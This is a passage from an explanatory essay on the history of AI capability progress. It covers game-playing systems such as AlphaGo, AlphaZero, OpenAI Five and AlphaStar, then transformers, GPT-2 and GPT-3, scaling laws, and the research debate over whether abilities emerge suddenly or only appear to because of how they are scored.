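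The rating record allows a rough check. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan upwards, and each grade is worth about one handicap stone, a free move at the start. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* converts games against people to this scale. It puts the leading program of late 1997 at about 6 kyu. In March 2013 Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a top-grade professional, with four handicap stones, a result equivalent to about 5.5 dan. Programs had therefore gained 10.5 grades in just over 15 years, or 0.7 a year. Lee's level is 9 dan on the same scale, so AlphaGo gained at least 3.5 grades in three years. That gain would have taken five years at the old rate, which puts AlphaGo about two years ahead of the earlier trend. If AlphaGo was a full grade stronger than Lee, as a 4–1 score would suggest, it was nearer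 three and a half years ahead.

These figures rest on a handful of games, and the trend was never smooth. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors hardly helped Go programs, until tree search let them use the extra power. AlphaGo came slightly later than Yamashita's extension of the faster post-2006 trend predicted, but it looked like a leap compared with the slowdown just before it. None of these comparisons shows a jump close to the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

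Much of the jump also came from hardware. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. According to Brundage, a version with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, and the extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. The day before the match with Lee, Brundage applied the same relationship between hardware and playing strength to the match's longer thinking time and found that the extra time might be enough for AlphaGo to reach Lee's level.

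This somewhat understates the networks' contribution, since they allowed a Go program to make good use of so many graphics processors. Even without search, AlphaGo's networks played about as well as the best earlier programs. However, other teams were already adding neural networks, and Facebook's program had gained two or three grades in a few months. The mechanism did change, but playing strength in 2016 moved faster along the existing trend, and this took an unusually large team and a great deal of hardware.

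### AlphaZero

Brundage also pointed out that nobody knew how much of AlphaGo's strength came from training on human games. DeepMind answered this in 2017, first with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, and then with AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with only the rules and a network with random weights.

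A single network produces both the move probabilities p and the expected result v. For every move in training, the program runs 800 simulated lines of play, which give an improved set of probabilities π. When the game ends with result z (+1, 0 or −1), training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the network better at predicting who wins, and the second makes its first guess more like the conclusion of the search. A better first guess makes the next search stronger, which gives the network something better to imitate. Play improves from random to superhuman by repeating this loop.

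| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60, 0, 40 |

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by choosing better which ones to consider. Its training times were short because some 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games. One chip would have needed about five years for the chess run.

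Silver and colleagues used a general method, but they trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only that game. The chess network takes an 8-by-8 board as input and chooses among 4,672 encoded chess moves, so it cannot process a Go position.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Unlike chess or Go players, players of the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II* act continuously and see only part of the map, and a plan may take many minutes to work. OpenAI Five, a team of five copies of one network, made about 20,000 decisions in a typical *Dota 2* game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

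DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league in *StarCraft II* later that year and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It had started by imitating nearly a million recorded human games, because random play almost never produces a sensible strategy in the game.

By 2019, trained networks could pursue a goal through thousands of steps, with hidden information and opponents who adapted. They needed an enormous amount of practice to do so. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of *Dota 2* in ten months, while a professional who has put in 20,000 hours has played the equivalent of a little over two years without a break. The World Economic Forum's *Man vs machine* (2016) reported a similar comparison by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who said that AlphaGo needed millions of practice games where a human expert needs thousands.

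What the systems learned transferred poorly, even within the same game. OpenAI Five could play only 17 of *Dota 2*'s more than 100 characters, and DeepMind trained separate AlphaStar agents for the three *StarCraft II* factions. OpenAI's researchers kept changing the network and the game over the months of training, and they used a set of techniques called "surgery" to continue training after such changes without starting again. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chan, Farhi and colleagues, 2019) lists surgery among the project's main pieces of work.

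### What the game players lacked

These systems met most of the usual definition of an agent, but nobody could use them for ordinary work, because most jobs have neither a running score nor a simulator that can run thousands of years of practice in a few months.

A person who takes up a new game already knows a lot about objects, maps and other people's intentions. DQN and AlphaZero began with random weights. AlphaStar first learned from human games, but these were all games of *StarCraft II*. An agent with so little prior knowledge has to discover almost everything by trial and error, which fails when rewards are rare, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and is dangerous when mistakes can do serious harm.

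The systems also could not take instructions. A human player can respond to "get the key, but don't lose a life" or "play for a draw". To make DQN or AlphaZero do something similar, a programmer had to write a new reward and retrain the network. Reinforcement learning became useful for a much wider range of work only in the 2020s, when developers applied it to language models. These models had already learned a great deal about the world from text and could accept tasks described in words.

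## 2017 to 2021: language models that do many tasks

Until the late 2010s, developers usually trained a separate network for each language task. A network that translated French, for example, could not summarise news stories. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues) called such systems "narrow experts". By 2018 developers could save some effort by pretraining one network on general text and then fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples of one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that good results still took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples per task. A person usually needs only an instruction or a couple of examples.

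### Learning tasks by predicting text

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability a model gives to a whole text is the product of its predictions for each token in turn:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, and p(s₂ | s₁) is the probability of the second given the first. The model writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again.

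Predicting text well sometimes requires doing a task. Suppose that in a story a meal costs £18, Anna pays with a £20 note, and her change is £2. A model that can subtract will predict the "2" better than one that can't. Web pages also contain translations, summaries, and questions followed by answers. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform such tasks because doing so improves its predictions. Nobody would have to label data, and a user could specify the task in ordinary words, as part of the text the model continues.

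### The transformer

Most earlier language networks were recurrent. They read one token at a time and updated a list of numbers, called the hidden state, at each step. The most widely used kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network has to finish token 99 before it can start on token 100, so it makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Information from the first token also has to survive 99 updates to affect the hundredth.

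*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a network that replaces recurrence with attention, which lets each position take information directly from any other. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, but the transformer was the first translation model of its type to use neither recurrence nor convolution.

For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers called the query, the key and the value. It compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys to decide how much of each value to use:

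Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the length of each key. Softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

As an example, take a model that has read "Anna dropped the glass and it" and must predict the next word. Suppose the query at "it" is (2, 1, 0, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. Leaving out the minor words, the calculation might go like this:

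| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √d | e to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.035 |
| dropped | (1, 1, 2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.259 |
| glass | (2, 1, 3, 1) | 6 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.705 |

For "glass", the product of query and key is 2×2 + 1×1 + 0×3 + 1×1 = 6. If the first numbers in the three words' values are 2, 4 and 10, the first number passed on to "it" is 0.035×2 + 0.259×4 + 0.705×10, or about 8.2. The position of "it" now holds mostly information about the glass, and some about dropping, which makes "broke" easier to predict. Training sets the weights that produce the queries, keys and values.

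The 2017 transformer ran eight of these calculations side by side in each layer, so that different ones could follow different relationships between words. After each attention step, a small ordinary network processed every position separately. The transformer also added numbers marking each token's place, because attention by itself ignores word order. In training, the network can work on every position of a text at once, because a mask stops each position from using later tokens. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length.

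Vaswani and colleagues tested the design mainly on translation. Their smaller model trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors and scored 27.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The best earlier system, which combined several networks, had scored 26.4 with about 23 times as much training compute. A larger transformer reached 28.4, but both models could still only translate.

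### GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, was a transformer trained only to predict text. Radford and colleagues collected about eight million web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts and trained models of four sizes on them, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested the models on tasks without further training, a set-up known as zero-shot.

GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a test of questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four comparison systems that had learned from more than 127,000 examples. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, the four versions of GPT-2 scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%, from smallest to largest, against a previous best of 59%. GPT-2 was far from useful on other tasks, and correctly answered only about 4% of the questions in a set of real Google searches.

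### GPT-3

Brown and colleagues kept nearly the same design but made the model more than 100 times larger. They trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They also trained seven smaller versions on the same amount of text, the smallest with 125 million parameters.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) mainly tested GPT-3 on few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains some solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. For instance, given "cold: hot, up: down, early:", the model should continue with "late". The model's parameters don't change, so it doesn't retain what it learns from the examples after the text ends.

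One task was to recover a word such as "succession" after someone had put a random symbol between every two letters. GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time when it had only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with 100. Such puzzles are probably rare on the web, so Brown and colleagues thought the model really was learning the task from the prompt. They left open how often few-shot learning means acquiring a new skill and how often it means recognising a familiar one. (Later work traced part of the behaviour to particular attention heads.)

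The table gives few-shot accuracy, in percent, at five of the eight sizes.

| Task | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 7 | 32 | 52 | 58 | 71 |
| Two-digit addition | 2 | 5 | 12 | 56 | 100 |
| Three-digit addition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 80 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 0 | 4 | 11 | 27 | 67 |
| Reading a reversed word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

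Memorisation does not explain GPT-3's addition scores. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 three-digit additions from the test and found only 17. Some of the model's errors also came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating the answers.

On the trivia questions, GPT-3 slightly outscored a fine-tuned system that could look things up in 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, it scored 71.8, well below the best fine-tuned model's 89.0. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance.

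### Scaling laws

OpenAI had some reason to expect that a larger model would do better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. The shape of the network, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly affected the pretraining loss. Size mattered much more. With enough text and training, the loss followed

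L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and positions. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Similar power laws held for the amount of text and the amount of compute.

Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. They recommended spending most of any increase on a larger model. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times larger and the text 1.8 times longer. Developers followed this advice and trained several models larger than GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, roughly the same amount as GPT-3.

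Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this was a mistake. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for parameters N and training tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second is the penalty for a limited number of parameters, and the third is the penalty for limited training. Compute is roughly 6ND. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and the team used about the same compute to train a smaller model, Chinchilla, on much more text. Putting both into the formula, along with GPT-3, gives:

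| | GPT-3 | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for size | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for training | 0.251 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 2.002 | 1.993 | 1.937 |

Gopher has 105 billion more parameters than GPT-3, which lower its predicted loss by only 0.009. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, yet its predicted loss is about 0.06 lower than Gopher's. In practice, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

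Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. At Chinchilla's size that means 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. They traced the earlier error partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters and normally shrinks over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and measured some losses partway through, when the steps were still large. Short training therefore looked less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the Chinchilla fit, questions the corrected constants and their reported margins of error.

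### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

GPT-3's loss stayed close to the earlier power law, although its training used about 100 times more compute than the law had covered. Task scores changed far less regularly as the models grew. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, going from 350 million to 760 million parameters should reduce the loss by about 6%, and accuracy on two-digit addition stayed at about 4%. Going from 6.7 billion to 13 billion should reduce the loss by about 5%, yet accuracy on addition rose from 12% to 56%. Trivia scores rose by ten points at the first step and six at the second.

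The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sums make up very little of it. A model could therefore go from failing at addition to mastering it with almost no visible effect on the loss. Conversely, someone who knew GPT-3's loss in advance could not have worked out from it that the model would add three-digit numbers and still fail to read words backwards. (Since 2022 researchers have disputed how far such sudden gains depend on the scoring.)

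The average across 42 benchmarks rose fairly smoothly as models grew, and it rose faster when the prompt contained examples, so larger models seemed to gain more from the same prompt. On LAMBADA, presenting the task as fill-in-the-blank with examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by about 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10.

### Where the efficiency came from

Progress came from larger budgets and from better methods, which reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated in 2024 that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible.

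They first replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer with all the improvements they tested saved a factor of 7.9. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. After subtracting the part of the loss that no model can remove, they found that the remaining loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.067 for LSTMs and compute^−0.093 for transformers. Ten times the compute thus removes about 14% of the remaining loss for an LSTM and 19% for a transformer, and the gap widens as compute increases further. In these experiments, the transformer was about 8 times more efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one. Extrapolation gives about 77 times at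 the compute levels of 2017.

At 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360 times since the LSTM. The move to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues another 3.7. Because the gains multiply, the researchers compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer accounts for 72% of the total. A developer with a very small compute budget would have seen a total gain of only about 20 times, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

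The exact figures are very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and 2023 compute budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than the one used to train it. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves fixed at a measured point. The researchers may also have missed settings that would help LSTMs at large scale. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is more secure than any single multiplier, because it appeared within the range they tested.

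This makes an important invention hard to recognise early. A small experiment in 2017 would have shown the transformer to be a good improvement, but not a several-hundred-fold one. It also makes it harder to speak of a steady rate of algorithmic progress. Growing training budgets alone can make the same series of transformers appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when researchers compare it with LSTMs, but nothing when they compare it with an ordinary transformer.

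### What kind of transition it was

GPT-3's pretraining loss followed the existing trend, but the model was somewhat larger than the trend in size predicted. The largest ordinary ("dense") language models had grown from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in early 2020, or roughly tenfold every nine months. GPT-3 was ten times larger again and came only three months later, about six months ahead of that pace.

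The clearest change in mechanism came in 2017, when the transformer replaced recurrence with attention. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were both transformers, so the difference in what they could do came mostly from scale, although larger networks may also have learned new internal methods.

The case that these models could do a new range of tasks is much stronger. Before GPT-2, a developer had to collect examples of each new language task and train a system on them. With GPT-3, anyone with access could describe the task or show a few examples, and the same model would often do it passably. Unlike the game-playing systems, it could switch from trivia to translation to arithmetic without a new reward or further training.

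Whether GPT-3 passed a practical threshold depends on the task. It could already write text plausible enough to be useful or misused. When about 80 people tried to tell its short news articles from real ones, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the same test with a deliberately bad model, accuracy was 86%. For high accuracy on a single task, fine-tuning a model for that task usually still worked better.

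Some researchers had doubted that scale would achieve this much. Earlier in 2020, Bisk, Holtzman and others noted that doubling a model's size had recently added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, and argued that using more and more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then beat the previous best LAMBADA score by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called GPT-3's ability to do tasks from few or no examples surprising, and noted that GPT-2 mostly lacked it. Participants at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

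OpenAI's researchers were probably less surprised. Kaplan and colleagues had predicted that larger models would perform better, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 to test whether learning from examples would improve with scale, as the loss had. But they had no scaling law for individual tasks. On two-digit addition, the six smallest models scored between 2% and 12%, and extrapolating from those scores would not have predicted 100%.

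## 2022 to 2024: the dispute over abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 researchers began to treat the contrast between GPT-3's predictable loss and its erratic task scores as a general feature of large language models. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called it paradoxical that a model's average performance on text is predictable while its specific abilities are not. They thought the predictable performance encourages developers to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable abilities make it hard to anticipate what will happen when people use the models.

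### The evidence for sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities, which only the larger models have. On a graph of score against scale, measured mainly by training compute, the curve for such an ability stays flat near random guessing and then climbs well above it. The main examples come from OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, each a family of models in several sizes.

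The table shows where some of the scores left chance. MMLU is the multiple-choice test of academic subjects on which Chinchilla beat Gopher.

| Task | Family | Largest model near chance | Next model up | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion parameters, 1.2 × 10²² operations | 13 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 1.9 times |
| The same arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion, 2.3 × 10²² | 69 billion, 1.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 times |
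| Does a word mean the same in two sentences? | PaLM | 62 billion, 2.9 × 10²³ | 540 billion, 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 times |
| MMLU | Gopher | 7.1 billion, 1.3 × 10²² | 280 billion, 5.5 × 10²³ | 43 times |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion, 8.5 × 10²¹ | 70 billion, 5.6 × 10²³ | 66 times |

GPT-3's arithmetic is the most convincing case because the score jumped over less than a doubling of compute. The MMLU results are much weaker evidence because DeepMind had no Chinchilla model between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The score could have risen gradually over a 66-fold range of compute, and the graph would look the same.

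The thresholds also depend on more than scale. LaMDA needed about five times as much compute as GPT-3 to begin solving the same sums. On 14 other tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models that were larger than it and trained with more compute did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason. Fine-tuning a model to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got similar results with 11 billion.

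Researchers sometimes blamed a model's design for a failure that more scale would fix. GPT-3 could not tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and Brown and colleagues thought this might be because it reads text in only one direction. They suggested training a two-directional model of similar size. PaLM had the same one-directional design as GPT-3 but passed the test with about eight times the compute.

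### Sudden and steady tasks in BIG-bench

Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that researchers from many institutions contributed. Two members of Wei's team went through 210 of them by hand and judged that scores on 58 rose steadily with scale. Scores on 25 tasks stayed near chance until the largest GPT-3 or LaMDA models, and scores on another group stayed there until PaLM. Every model failed dozens of other tasks, and 40 had results too noisy or irregular to classify.

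The tasks on which abilities appeared suddenly had little in common. Wei and colleagues had expected a disproportionate number to involve reasoning, but tasks tagged as logical or causal reasoning were not especially likely to show jumps. Jumps were fairly uncommon in arithmetic and mathematics, although the earliest examples had come from arithmetic. They were most common in tasks involving analogies, ambiguous words, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding.

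BIG-bench also has a formula for suddenness, which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, later used in their case against emergence:

suddenness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared changes between neighbouring sizes)

The sign is negative if the highest score comes from a smaller model than the lowest score does. If five models score 2, 3, 4, 3 and 60, the changes are 1, 1, −1 and 57, the median of their squares is 1, and the suddenness is 58. Scores of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 cover a slightly wider range, but every change is 15, so the suddenness is 4.

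This number is not entirely reliable, because a perfectly steady rise gets a higher value when there are more models. With thirteen evenly improving models instead of five, the value would be 12. Judging by eye can also give inconsistent results. A task about the periodic table appears in Schaeffer's paper as an example of a published sudden ability, but on Wei's list as a steady one.

### All-or-nothing scoring

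Schaeffer and colleagues agreed that the scores jumped. Their objection was that the scoring rule can turn steady improvement into a cliff.

Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Under exact-match scoring the model earns a point only if all ten are right, which happens with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each symbol right | Average number of wrong symbols | Chance that the whole answer is right |
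|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As per-symbol accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the number of wrong symbols falls by one at each step. The exact-match score rises from 0.1% to 35%, with most of the gain in the last step. Someone who saw only the exact-match scores would think the first three models could not do the task.

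The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so the chance of getting all n tokens of an answer right is e^(−n × loss). If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, as scaling laws predict, the exact-match score must also rise smoothly, but the curve is steeper for longer answers. The average number of wrong tokens, n(1 − p), falls much more evenly.

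Small tests make the effect worse. A model with p = 0.5 would get every question wrong on 91% of 100-question tests, even though its true score is slightly above zero. Plotting only a few large models also makes the effect worse, because the graph can end up with no models that have intermediate scores.

Multiple-choice scoring has a similar flaw. The usual rule gives full marks if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and zero otherwise. If the most likely wrong option has a probability of 0.25, the score stays at zero as the right option rises from 0.10 to 0.24, then jumps to full marks by 0.26. The Brier score avoids this jump by adding up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest.

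Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by asking four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Exact-match scores jumped with model size when the answer had four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by counting the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. As they had predicted, exact-match accuracy fell by a roughly constant factor with each additional digit.

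"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined published BIG-bench results for models that weren't publicly available to query. At most five of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules ever produced a jump. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand occurred under two rules, exact match and the multiple-choice grade. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common the two rules are, because if most tasks use them, most jumps will occur under them anyway. It is more informative to compare two scores on the same tasks, and where LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped, its Brier score improved without a jump.

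Schaeffer and colleagues also suspected that some of the jumps were due to chance. Researchers had a huge number of curves to examine, from at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and some 10 model families. (The paper gives about a million combinations, though these numbers multiply to 88,000.) A few curves would probably look sudden by chance alone.

### Creating jumps in vision models

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no sudden abilities in vision models, so they tried to create some by changing how the models were scored. They trained small networks called autoencoders, which squeeze a photograph through a narrow layer and then rebuild it. The average error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff. By that measure, small networks could hardly rebuild any images, and the ability appeared suddenly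 in slightly larger ones.

The same method worked with transformers that classified handwritten characters. Accuracy rose gradually with model size on single characters, but abruptly on short sequences where the transformer got credit only if it classified every character correctly. LeNet-style convolutional networks gave a similar result on sets of up to five handwritten digits.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump on its own. They can't establish that this happened in any particular language model, and the paper says that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer was less cautious in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, where he said the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric.

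### Jumps that remain

Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think the paper fully dispelled the idea of emergence. The two sides disagreed partly about how to interpret similar findings. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on six of the tasks where scores rose suddenly, and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. On the three tasks that required models to write out an answer, however, the loss also began to fall faster at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. Wei and colleagues pointed out that they could not predict that size from these results.

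On three tasks, they had also tried scores that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of those scores can produce jumps themselves. BLEU and a version of ROUGE, which compare an answer with a reference text, both dropped sharply in simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues when the error rate per token went from 5% to 10%.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They scored models on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, by the probability the models gave to the right answer. Although this score is continuous, both curves stayed flat at chance for a while before rising steadily. This rise is more gradual than a sudden jump but almost as hard to predict, because nothing in the flat stretch indicates where it will end.

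GPT-3's two-digit addition allows another check. If each answer has three digits and the model gets them right independently, the chance of getting a digit right is the cube root of the score.

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2% | 27% |
| 1.3 billion | 5% | 37% |
| 6.7 billion | 12% | 49% |
| 13 billion | 56% | 82% |
| 175 billion | 100% | 100% |

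The curve per digit is much smoother, and the small models no longer look incapable. But going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters added 12 points, and then just doubling the size to about 13 billion added 33. This calculation is rough, because the digits of a sum are not independent and some answers have only two digits, but scoring does not seem to explain the whole jump. The four models in Schaeffer's tests had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, too widely spaced to show what happened around 13 billion.

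A smoother score is also little help to someone who needs the whole answer. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong person or nowhere, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. Snell and colleagues made this point about policy too, because the outcomes that governments care about may be all-or-nothing. In the ten-symbol example, a model that improves from 0.5 to 0.9 per symbol goes from useless to right a third of the time. Users would meet a practical threshold there even though the underlying trend never broke. (Agents face the same multiplication, since their errors compound over the steps of a long task.)

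The scoring objection is therefore a good reason to distrust a claimed break in trend that rests only on exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Even where the objection applies, newer models can do a range of tasks that earlier models could not.

Later work has mostly kept Wei's definition and cited the objection alongside it. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, do both, then propose their own mathematical definition. They define emergent intelligence by the performance a design approaches as its data, size and training steps grow without limit, and they derive conditions under which such a limit exists. By their criteria, designs like GPT-2 qualify and designs like GPT-1 do not. This definition might help a developer choose a design that keeps improving with scale, but a forecaster wants to know at what finite size a particular score will rise above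 chance.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

If a score that jumps suddenly depends on a quantity that changes smoothly, a forecaster could try to extrapolate that quantity and convert it into a score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines why this often fails for multiple-choice tests, using five families of openly available models and a dozen benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured how closely the model's result tracked training compute at each stage of scoring.

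The scoring starts with the log of the probability that the model gives the right answer, out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between this number and compute was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. The next stage considers only the listed options and calculates the right answer's share of their total probability. The correlation with compute was then above 0.75 for only 40% of questions. Converting that share to right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The correlation weakened in the same order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics.

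To predict a multiple-choice score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of every wrong option will change, as well as that of the right answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 1%, with the other 97% going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 10% and 12%. The right answer has become five times as likely, but its share of the probability given to the two options has fallen from 67% to 45%, so the larger model gets the question wrong.

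This also qualifies the 2023 paper. Switching to the Brier score had removed LaMDA's jumps, but the Brier score also depends on the wrong options, and in the 2024 study it tracked compute no better than the right answer's share did. So a score can change without sudden jumps and still be hard to forecast. These results are for single questions, and the average over a whole benchmark may be easier to forecast because some of the fluctuations cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues thought that researchers might eventually find scaling laws for the wrong options.

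### Predicting from many existing models

One way around the problem is to predict a model's score on a difficult test from its scores on easier ones, rather than from compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, gathered results for 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Three summary scores derived from these results captured about 97% of the variation between the models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. Within each family, the first score rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, though families differed in how much ability they got from the same compute.

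Ruan and colleagues then modelled the score on a harder task as an S-curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here x is a weighted sum of the three summary scores plus a constant. Equal steps in x produce very unequal steps in the score, which is 2% at x = −4, 12% at −2, 50% at 0 and 88% at 2. If only two or three models lie along such a curve, the rise can easily look like a jump, and Ruan and colleagues thought this had happened in much of the earlier work.

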